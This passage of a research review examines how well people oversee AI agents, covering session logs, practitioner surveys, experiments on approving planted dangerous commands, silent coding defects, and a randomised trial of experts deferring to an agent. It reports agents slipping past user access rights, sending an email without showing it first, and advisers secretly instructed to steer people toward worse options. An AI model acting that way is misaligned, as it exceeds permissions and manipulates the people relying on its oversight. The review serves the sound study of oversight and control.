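A user who dislikes an agent's work can delete it without comment. Tang and colleagues exclude such cases because the conversation contains no sign of them. Baumann and colleagues capture some of them by comparing the agent's code with what the developer committed. People deleted 30% of the agent's code, which suggests that silent rejection is common. But if a developer abandons everything the agent did, the session never reaches the public record. The researchers rate the success of sessions at 73 out of 100 on average, and they calculate that the average would be 51 if abandoned failures missing from the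 record made up 30% of all sessions.

Logs also show little about what users read. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study that compared experienced developers' prompts with video of their work, warns that even time spent viewing code doesn't show whether the person understood it. In its small sample, the types of developer who most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time testing it themselves, so a chat log alone might make them look the most careful.

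A lot of review happens outside the recorded session. A colleague may read the code a day later, or a company may have staff check what its agent produces before customers see it. Anthropic acknowledges that an API customer's agent can look fully autonomous even when a person reviews its output later. Such review would mean there is more oversight than appears in the logs. But people who review the code don't necessarily review what the agent did to produce it, and only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions.

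AI models assigned most of the labels in these studies. They were good at judging whether a breakdown had been resolved but bad at judging how serious it was. The academic researchers published their tests, and anyone can reread the public sessions to check the labels. Outsiders can't check the labels in Anthropic's records this way, where Claude often judged sessions with Claude.

Nearly all of these figures describe interactive sessions, in which a person is at least nominally present. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use from its study of expertise, although it calls such use "a substantial share of activity". When a program starts an agent on a schedule, there may be nobody to interrupt the agent or answer its questions, and the records described here contain almost no information about who checks that work.

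## Surveys of practitioners, firms and workers

Session records contain little about agents that run inside a company's own systems, where the person checking the work may never message the agent. Researchers can survey the people who build those agents, as well as office workers who have never programmed. The answers depend on what respondents notice, remember and are willing to admit, and on how they understand the question.

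### How far agents go before a person steps in

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. The researchers recruited survey respondents at events about agents, through an online course at the University of California, Berkeley, and on social media. Some of the researchers work at IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, which both helped fund the study, along with Google, Amazon and others.

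The survey drew 306 valid responses, but its main findings come from the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. Most questions were optional. Of those 86 respondents, 60 answered the question about how far the agent can proceed on its own, and 31 answered the one about how the team checks quality.

Of the 60 agents, 47% could take at most four steps before they needed input from the user, and 68% could take at most ten. Pan and colleagues describe these as steps before "human intervention", but they asked how many steps could run "until user input is required", and user input doesn't have to involve checking the work. An agent that looks up three documents, answers an employee's question and waits for the next question would count among the 47%, even if nobody checks the answer.

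Ten steps may also not be a tight limit, since even an expert's prompt to Claude Code typically led to only about 12 actions, though builders may count steps differently.

When Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research systems, they found that agents could take more steps alone. They conclude that teams reduce an agent's autonomy as they prepare it for deployment. This is plausible, but they compared different systems rather than following the same ones over time, so simple agents may just be more likely to be deployed.

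### Why teams choose simple workflows

In the interviews, 16 of the 20 teams had given their agent a fixed sequence of tasks. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each task but cannot change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sandbox where automated tests checked its code.

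Teams told Pan and colleagues that they gave up some capability to make agents more reliable and easier to control. They often had no quick way to tell whether an agent was right. A programming agent's code can be tested right away, but mistakes by an agent that handles insurance may go unnoticed until a company loses money or a patient's approval is late. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no standard set of test tasks with known answers.

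Many teams therefore limited the damage a mistake could do. Six let their agents read information but not change anything. One of these agents diagnoses faults in live systems and proposes a plan for engineers to carry out. Three other teams used sandboxes or simulated environments. Another gave its agent the user's access rights, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

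Some teams had a second AI model score the agent's answers. All of these teams also sent the low-scoring answers to human reviewers. At least two also sent reviewers a random sample of high-scoring answers, which is a sensible precaution because the scoring model can be wrong even when it is confident.

### What developers say they allow

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed about 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026. Its report, *Agents on a leash* (2026), found that 59% used agents at work, compared with 31% in its 2025 survey. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%.

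Most respondents reported limiting what agents could do. Some 63% rarely or never let them run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from changing systems without approval. Accuracy and security were the main worries, but the share of respondents who strongly agreed that they were barriers had fallen since 2025, from 57% to 47% for accuracy and from 56% to 44% for security.

Stack Overflow's figures suggest that up to 37% of agent users let agents run on autopilot at least sometimes, so its conclusion that users are not willing to risk full autonomy is too strong. That conclusion also fits poorly with Anthropic's records, in which a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started with permissions bypassed.

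The two sources can both be right, because the survey counts people and the records count sessions. Suppose nine developers each run two sessions a week and approve every action, while a tenth runs 20 on autopilot. A survey would find that 90% never use autopilot, but over half of the sessions (20 of 38) would be on autopilot. The populations also differ, since many of Stack Overflow's respondents used GitHub Copilot, not Claude Code.

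Some people may also be wrong about their own settings. The OpenAI staff who let Codex run any Python command without asking could have sincerely said that their agent made no unapproved changes.

### What "human in the loop" can mean

Builders and regulators often say that an agent has a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part somewhere in its work. Of the 31 teams that told Pan and colleagues how they check quality, 74% used a human-in-the-loop method, 52% had an AI model check the output, and 42% used fixed rules.

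In their abstract, Pan and colleagues write that 74% of teams "depend primarily on human evaluation". However, respondents could choose as many methods as they liked and were not asked which they relied on most. The human category included expert review, checking citations, ratings from a crowd of reviewers, and red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail. A team whose only human check was red teaming would count towards the 74%, even if nobody read the agent's everyday output. The figure is also imprecise, because with 31 respondents the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points even if the researchers had chosen them at random.

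Several well-known figures on human involvement leave similar questions open:

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 68% of deployed agents (Pan and colleagues) | The agent needs user input within ten steps | Whether the user checks anything before replying |
| 74% of teams (Pan and colleagues) | The team uses at least one human method to check quality | How much of the agent's output anyone checks |
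| 60% of respondents (Stack Overflow) | The person blocks unapproved changes to systems | Whether they approve each action or a whole category in advance |

A survey could get more useful answers by asking what share of an agent's actions someone looked at last week, and whether they looked before or after the agent acted. Many respondents probably wouldn't know, and that would be useful to learn too.

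### Hours spent minding AI

*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who did most of their work on a computer. The survey ran in December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents reported spending an average of 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", the report's term for the work of making AI usable.

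The 6.4 hours cover all AI tools, including chatbots, though news coverage can make the figure sound like time spent supervising agents. Workers spent 2.3 of those hours giving the AI background information, which is closer to briefing than to oversight. They spent another 3.9 hours supervising outputs (2.2) and debugging (1.7), and the remaining 0.2 hours on other tasks such as cleaning up.

These figures are people's own estimates. Hinds and colleagues report that 6.4 hours a week is 37% of the time respondents spend with AI. That implies a total of about 17 hours a week, which seems high even for a sample that leans towards heavy AI users. Paul Leonardi, one of the researchers, says in the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* that most people don't realise how much time they spend working on the tools, which is a reason both to study the problem and to doubt their estimates.

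Respondents also said that AI automation saved them about 11 hours a week. Some may have already deducted the time they spent checking when they estimated this saving, so the net gain could be more than the 4.6 hours left after subtracting 6.4 hours of checking.

The report comes from the Work AI Institute and appears on the website of Glean, which sells a workplace AI platform. Several of the researchers are university academics, but the advice suits Glean, the sponsor. Glean's press release *Workers say AI saves 11 hours a week* attributes the lost gains to a lack of context, and the report recommends buying platforms that supply it. Yet workers whose AI tools could reach the information they needed spent only 9% less of their AI time on botsitting, so most of this work would probably remain even with better access to information.

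People who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for those who reported little benefit. They were also more likely to have caught and fixed an AI error in the past month (79% against 64%). Checking may help make AI useful to them, or careful workers may both check more and use AI better.

Hinds and colleagues also report that 69% of AI users admit to "botshitting", which they define as delivering AI-generated work without verifying it, understanding it or being able to stand behind it. The survey items behind this figure go beyond that definition to include using unapproved tools (38%) and blaming AI for one's own mistakes (28%), either of which a person could do after checking the work thoroughly. Two other items are closer to a failure of oversight: 41% sometimes delivered work they couldn't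 explain if asked, and 12% knowingly delivered output they believed was wrong. The share who couldn't explain their work was 24% among light users and 54% among heavy users.

### How much control workers want to keep

Between January and May 2025, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers about tasks from their own jobs. The survey covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers rated, on a five-point scale, how much human involvement each task should have. At level 1 the agent does the task alone, at level 3 the person and the agent are equal partners, and at level 5 the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement. Fifty-two AI experts rated the level that was technically feasible.

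Workers and experts agreed on the level of human involvement for 26.9% of the tasks. For 47.5%, workers chose more than the experts thought necessary, and for about a quarter they chose less.

Experts and workers often disagreed most about occupations that experts thought AI could largely handle. Experts rated 16 occupations as mostly level 1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. Equal partnership was the most common choice among workers in 47 occupations, and only editors mostly chose level 5.

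Shao and colleagues call the workers' ratings "desired" levels, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is partly a question of fact. A travel agent who chose level 4 may want to stay in control, or may know about difficulties an AI researcher has never encountered. Workers could also underestimate what AI can do.

In a separate question, workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do the whole task for them if it could. Their average answer was positive for 46.1% of tasks, but for only 17.1% in the arts, design and media. The most common reason for wanting this was to free up time for more valuable work. The two sets of answers don't conflict, because a person can want to hand over a tedious task and still think that somebody must supervise it.

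The results for any single task are rough. Tasks averaged at most about eight ratings from workers, and some had as few as two from experts. Experts agreed only moderately on the scale, at 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Random error would create many mismatches, but it wouldn't obviously make workers choose more involvement nearly twice as often as less, so the overall tendency is more trustworthy than the result for any one task.

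Shao and colleagues compared these wishes with records of how people used Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations that most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use. The researchers suggest that use lags behind what workers need. They may be right, but the share also depends on how many people work in those occupations, and chatbot use is a poor guide to what people would delegate to an agent.

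In Hinds and colleagues' later survey, 57% of workers wanted AI to automate more of their job than they expected it to. But 51% said AI had already taken over meaningful work they would have preferred to keep. Employers who ask only how much automation workers want would miss this complaint.

### Who answers, and how quickly the answers age

The 2025 figures in Stack Overflow's comparison come from its annual survey, which had more than 49,000 respondents (*Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI*, 2025). The April 2026 survey had about 1,100, enough to rule out chance as the reason agent use nearly doubled, but different kinds of people may have answered. The share who used no AI at all also rose, from 14% to 21%, which would be odd if the two surveys reached the same population.

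Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that people choose to take part in the annual survey, and that Stack Overflow promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) collected 30,903 responses, but a larger sample doesn't correct for how respondents were recruited. The survey's question about AI use now asks about "AI tools or AI agents", where earlier versions mentioned only tools, and the survey no longer asks whether respondents are developers by profession, so the annual figures aren't fully comparable.

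Other surveys define agents differently. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, asks in its *Survey Questions* about an "agent mode" in which AI works in the background and may make changes without direct oversight. A programmer who approves every command might report using agents in Stack Overflow's survey but not report using agent mode in DORA's. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) surveyed people who build agents for software engineering, and discarded nine of 89 responses because the respondents' descriptions didn't show that they had built one. Of the remaining 80, 55 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

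Survey results go out of date quickly. Many of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and the researchers warn against treating their percentages as "fixed prevalence estimates". The experts in Shao and colleagues' study were judging the AI of early 2025, so their views of what is feasible have probably become outdated faster than the workers' preferences.

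The same survey answer can mean different things at different times. A Claude Code user who said in April 2026 that the agent made no unapproved changes probably meant that they had approved the changes themselves. Now that auto mode is the default, the same answer could mean that a second AI model approved them.

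## Experiments on catching an agent's mistakes

Session records don't show which of the commands users approved were dangerous. Experimenters can address this by planting a dangerous command or a faulty result and counting how many people catch it.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic described a test like this in its August 2026 announcement about auto mode. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

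Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The automated approval check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%. The check's rate stayed flat. For 1,000 dangerous commands, these rates would mean:

| Who decides | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Testers, all sessions | 136 | 864 |
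| Testers, early in a session | about 170 | about 830 |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 50 | about 950 |
| Automated check | 890 | 110 |
| Both, if either can refuse | 896 | 104 |

The last row follows from the cases where the testers and the check disagreed. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the check allowed. There is little sign here that a person and an automated check catch what the other misses. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked and only 5% of those it let through, so they did worst on the commands that the check missed. The 5% figure is based on only six refusals, though, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used.

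### How far the result carries over

The testers had no stake in the code, and because they were paid to finish a coding task, they may have seen refusing a command as a delay. The experiment also measured detection by counting refusals, so a tester who noticed the danger but approved the command, assuming that nothing in a test environment mattered, counted as having missed it. Programmers working on their own projects would probably do better, but they would have to do much better to match the check. Even if they caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still let through about 450 in 1,000.

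The fall from 17% to 5% is uncertain because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. But approval fatigue and the rare-target effect both predict a decline, so at least part of the fall is probably real.

Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused in the experiment. That number matters because a check that refused every command would stop 100% of the dangerous ones. The company reports that at one customer, Gusto, the check refused at least one command in about 10% of sessions, so it doesn't refuse everything.

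A bigger limitation is that the commands were "clearly dangerous". An automated check should do well when the danger is visible in the command itself. Danger that depends on what the user meant, as in the "cancel my job" incident, is harder to detect, and the experiment didn't test such cases.

Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product, so an outside group should repeat the experiment. But a somewhat favourable design is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands under the check before it let through as many as the testers did.

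### Whether the check should replace the person

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm. This is good protection against the 104 commands in 1,000 that got past both the testers and the check, but it doesn't help when the task requires access to something valuable, such as a live database.

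Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand is sensible, but the experiment offers no evidence for it, since the participants caught so little. The best argument for the advice is that reviewing one important change differs from answering a fiftieth prompt, and Anthropic tested only the latter.

People might look harder at prompts if they had fewer to answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some evidence on this from people who don't work in software. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

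One group approved or denied all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary ones. For another group, an AI model allowed eight of the necessary actions, and people decided on the other ten, which included all seven unnecessary ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the unnecessary actions, so having fewer prompts did not noticeably help. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Some approvals were also surely not mistakes. For example, 30 of the 34 people in the first group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would be glad of.

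Yan also cites a stress test in which automated permission systems missed some cases where an agent overstepped because the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. The check may therefore do worse on everyday misunderstandings than the 89% in Anthropic's experiment. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans, but it notes that the announcement's data are specific to Claude Code.

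### What a prompt shows

People may also approve dangerous actions because the prompt leaves out information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the 290 user reports analysed in the paper.

Sometimes even seeing the full command isn't enough to catch a mistake. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so the user can spot the problem only by connecting the request to the earlier step.

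*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of the prompt that asks a person to approve an agent's action. The 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each. With a short description of the action, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 43% when the prompt added the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth version presented the same facts as the third, but with a sentence stating the combined effect of the agent's steps, and approvals fell to 24%.

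The extra information probably helped, since unsafe approvals fell by over 20 percentage points between the first version and the third. The further gain from rearranging the facts could be due to chance. People also refused harmless requests slightly more often as the prompts got longer. The median decision took 33 seconds with the fourth version, compared with 16 with the first. Over 50 prompts, the difference would add up to about 14 minutes, so a prompt like this makes more sense for a few important actions than for every command.

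Even with the shortest prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, as were seven of the 18 actions in Yan's experiment. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. Because of the rare-target effect, experiments with many unsafe requests probably make participants look more vigilant than they would be at work.

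### Faulty code that passes its tests

Checking an agent's finished work can take much longer than approving an action, which takes seconds. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but broke a stated requirement, which the researchers call a silent defect. They had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

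Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. They usually didn't suspect that they had missed one. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had made some effort to check. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily expose this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

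| Where the attempt ended | Number |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Over half of the failures therefore came from general checks that weren't aimed at any particular requirement, such as asking the agent to "check" its code. Telling these people to check more would help little, since they already believed they had checked. A tool that listed untested requirements might help more, but the researchers did not try one.

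Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so the difference doesn't only reflect how carefully they looked.

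A visible failure may have made people more alert, but only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this is weak evidence. If it holds up, a company that planted fake dangerous prompts to keep its users alert would have to plant them often.

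### Showing people what the agent did

If people miss errors because an agent's record is long and tedious, a better summary should help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The researchers used Magentic-UI, an agent made by Microsoft, where most of them work. Magentic-UI carries out tasks in a web browser and shows its user a plan, a description of each action, and screenshots.

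In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time with the ordinary display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task:

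| Summary | What it showed | Wrong answers that participants caught | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps as a diagram | 39% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | A short text linked to screenshots | 52% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | The task's requirements, and the assumptions the agent had made | 65% | 9.0 minutes |

The specification looks best for catching errors, but participants used each summary on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Their written explanations are more informative, because those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A diagram of steps that look sensible can reassure people about an answer even when one of the steps went wrong.

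In the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full record, with links from each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface (37 of 48 judgements) and 73% with the ordinary one (35 of 48).

The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the small gain, two extra correct judgements, came from rejecting fewer right answers. People who caught an error did so faster with the new interface, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was higher than with the ordinary interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. There were only 11 such cases for each interface,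 so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed to this. They prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own record, so it showed ticks for requirements the agent had wrongly recorded as met. A product would have to generate the checklist automatically, which could add more mistakes. Participants could also do the task themselves on the web, which the researchers think may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several participants said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life.

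People can also remember what an agent did and still miss its mistakes. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's work as a workflow recalled 94% of its major steps on average, significantly more than people who saw a chat record. Two of six people found one of the errors with the workflow, and nobody found it with the chat record. But the workflow gave little help with another error, in which the agent had accepted a fictional place in a CV as a location in Europe. The steps were fine, so a reader had to question the place itself to catch the error.

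The designs with the best evidence therefore give people something specific to check against what they wanted, such as by showing the original instruction beside the action that might violate it. A list of the agent's assumptions is promising for the same reason, but the third study found no increase in the number of errors people caught. Flowcharts and ticked checklists can make an agent's work look sound without making its flaws easier to find.

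### People who are new to agents

Most of these participants knew something about programming or agents, but *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, September 2025) reported on 31 people who had never used an agent. Each did two 20-minute tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides, while thinking aloud. They used Manus or Operator, which OpenAI has since merged into ChatGPT's agent.

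Participants mostly completed the tasks and liked the agents, but the researchers identified five barriers. People couldn't tell what the agents could do, were reluctant to trust them with things like passwords, had few good ways to steer them, often got no warning when an agent was stuck, and had too much text to read. One participant said of the running log, "It's just non-stop spewing."

Fourteen of the 31 users ran into at least one operational error. Operator would freeze without an error message, for example when it couldn't get into a website for making slides. Many users didn't realise that anything had failed, and some blamed their own prompts or their computer's security settings. The interviewer had to step in. Most of the average usability ratings were still good or excellent, so satisfaction scores can be high even when users don't notice an agent's failures. Newer agents may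 well report such failures better.

In *Assistant or Actor?* (July 2026), Pochampally, An and Chen had 20 computer science students use the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and rate how much they wanted it to ask first in each. The average was 4.65 out of 5 when the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. Checking which file to submit for a grade was the highest-stakes task, but the average was only 2.40, presumably because the agent just gave an answer that the student could verify before acting.

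All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them. The researchers call this "delegation regret", meaning that a person is satisfied with the agent's work but wishes it had asked permission first. The term fits some students better than others, since the task was to draft *and send* the email. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited for a review.

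These ratings show where people want the final say, but not whether they would catch a bad email, because the researchers planted no errors. Programmers have similar preferences. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints during a task to confirming everything at the end, but this result also measures only preference.

Participants in a third group in Yan's experiment wrote their own rules for when the agent could spend money, send or publish information, delete things, and read private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked about an unnecessary action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. This group blocked only 40% of the unnecessary actions, the lowest share of the three groups, yet all three reported feeling highly in control.

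Yan didn't test why people who had written rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the risk. Choosing "ask" protects people only if they are prepared to say no later, even though it looks like the cautious choice.

### What a laboratory task leaves out

None of the people in these experiments needed the agent's work for themselves. Anthropic's testers worked on code that wasn't theirs, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues told participants in two of their studies to imagine that they had requested the work. People using an agent for their own work have more reason to check it closely, but they may also be more impatient because they want the task finished, while testers are paid either way.

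Experimenters also have to write down what counts as correct. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants could reopen a full list of requirements at any time, whereas the requirements for real work are often partly in someone's head. The written list makes the laboratory task easier, but it also removes real users' advantage over any automated check, which is that they know what they meant. Sometimes there is no single right answer. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed each wanted to handle this differently.

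People probably put in less effort when the stakes are low. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said "These tasks felt low stakes" and that they would check more when it mattered. People may well mean this, but the answers from safety-critical developers in Wu and colleagues' survey give reason to doubt that they do check more.

A single session also leaves little room for learning. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done before they started the other three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants were better at recognising defects the second time, though they didn't check more often. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from suspecting a trap, as one participant admitted. It is still the largest improvement in catching faulty code in any of these experiments. It depended on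 participants hearing within the hour exactly which mistakes they had missed, which seldom happens at work.

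## Experiments on the overseer's judgement and skill

An experimenter who plants an error knows the right answer, but many of the decisions people make while working with an agent don't have one, such as what to measure or how to interpret ambiguous evidence. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts still make these decisions while the agent writes the code and does the calculations. Experts defer to the agent when they let its preference settle such a decision.

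### A trial with randomly assigned opinions

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether experts defer to an AI agent. Joren and Tamkin work at Anthropic, and Herdağdelen took part in its fellowship programme. The 50 participants practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or discontinue it.

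The work involved five decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces from Anthropic's announcement:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare productivity levels, adjusting for other differences | Compare how much productivity changed over time |
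| Which farms the estimate covers | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight the farms | Every farm equally | By how much each farm produces |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | Discontinue it |

Suppose a farm follows the service's advice, spends 15% more and harvests 10% more from the same land. Its yield per hectare rises by 10%, but its yield per unit of cost falls by about 4% (1.10 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.96). The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4%, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), so the service would meet the target on yield per hectare but miss it on yield per unit of cost. A cooperative might reasonably prefer the first measure if it is short of land, or the second if it is short of money.

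A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. One analyst's agent might argue for yield per hectare while another's argued for yield per unit of cost. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips. Because only chance determined which argument each analyst heard, the researchers could attribute large differences in the analysts' choices to the agent.

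On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time. The researchers had planned to estimate four effects:

| What the agent's side might change | Effect in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option participants chose on the four analytical decisions | 72 | below 0.001 |
| Whether participants abandoned a side they had already taken | 53 | below 0.001 |
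| Which recommendation participants made | 17 | 0.069 |
| Whether participants made a recommendation that conflicted with their own estimate | 23 | 0.110 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the agent's side had no effect, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05.

The 86% and the 72 points describe the same result. If the agent's side settled 72% of the decisions, and participants would have made the other 28% the same way whatever the agent argued, half of that 28% would still match the coin flip by luck. That adds 14 points, for a total of 86%. The agent therefore seems to have settled nearly three-quarters of the decisions, and the trial doesn't show that participants deferred on 86% of them.

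The effect on the recommendation was much less certain. With about 25 people in each group, a 17-point gap is roughly four people, and a trial this small could easily miss a real effect of that size. The agent had also already influenced the estimate participants used to make their recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the sides assigned on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

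A German report, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Late registration offers less protection against researchers choosing whichever analysis gives the best result. That hardly matters for a gap of 72 points, and the researchers claimed no significant effect on the recommendation, where it would have mattered more.

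### How participants explained their choices

When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. People who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

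A manager who read the participants' answers would have had little idea how much the agent contributed. The participants may still have been aware of its influence. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and people often repeat a colleague's good argument without naming the colleague.

Professionals can misjudge what influenced them. The neuroscience publication The Transmitter describes an experiment without AI agents in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the estate agents as much as they did students. The students admitted the influence, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

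### Why having no right answer matters

Research on overreliance usually depends on knowing the right answers. Researchers can then count how often people accept wrong advice, which means they rely on AI too much, and how often they reject right advice, which means they rely on it too little.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 participants. They rated four options for decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy, then consulted an AI adviser and rated the options again. Advisers with hidden instructions to promote a worse option multiplied the odds of people preferring it by roughly five to eight, and most people still called those advisers helpful. The advisers were conversational and not agents, but because one option was the best by design, the researchers could tell that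 people had ended up with worse choices.

Neither yield per hectare nor yield per unit of cost is a wrong choice, so a participant who followed the agent on everything could still produce a sound analysis, and a reviewer would find no mistakes. The coin flips made it possible to measure deferral across the whole group, but not in any one person, because an analyst who chose yield per hectare after her agent argued for it may have preferred it from the start.

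Deferring to the agent can therefore do harm even when no one makes a mistake. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Analysts who all defer to this agent would tend to reach the same conclusion, and their readers might think they had reached it independently.

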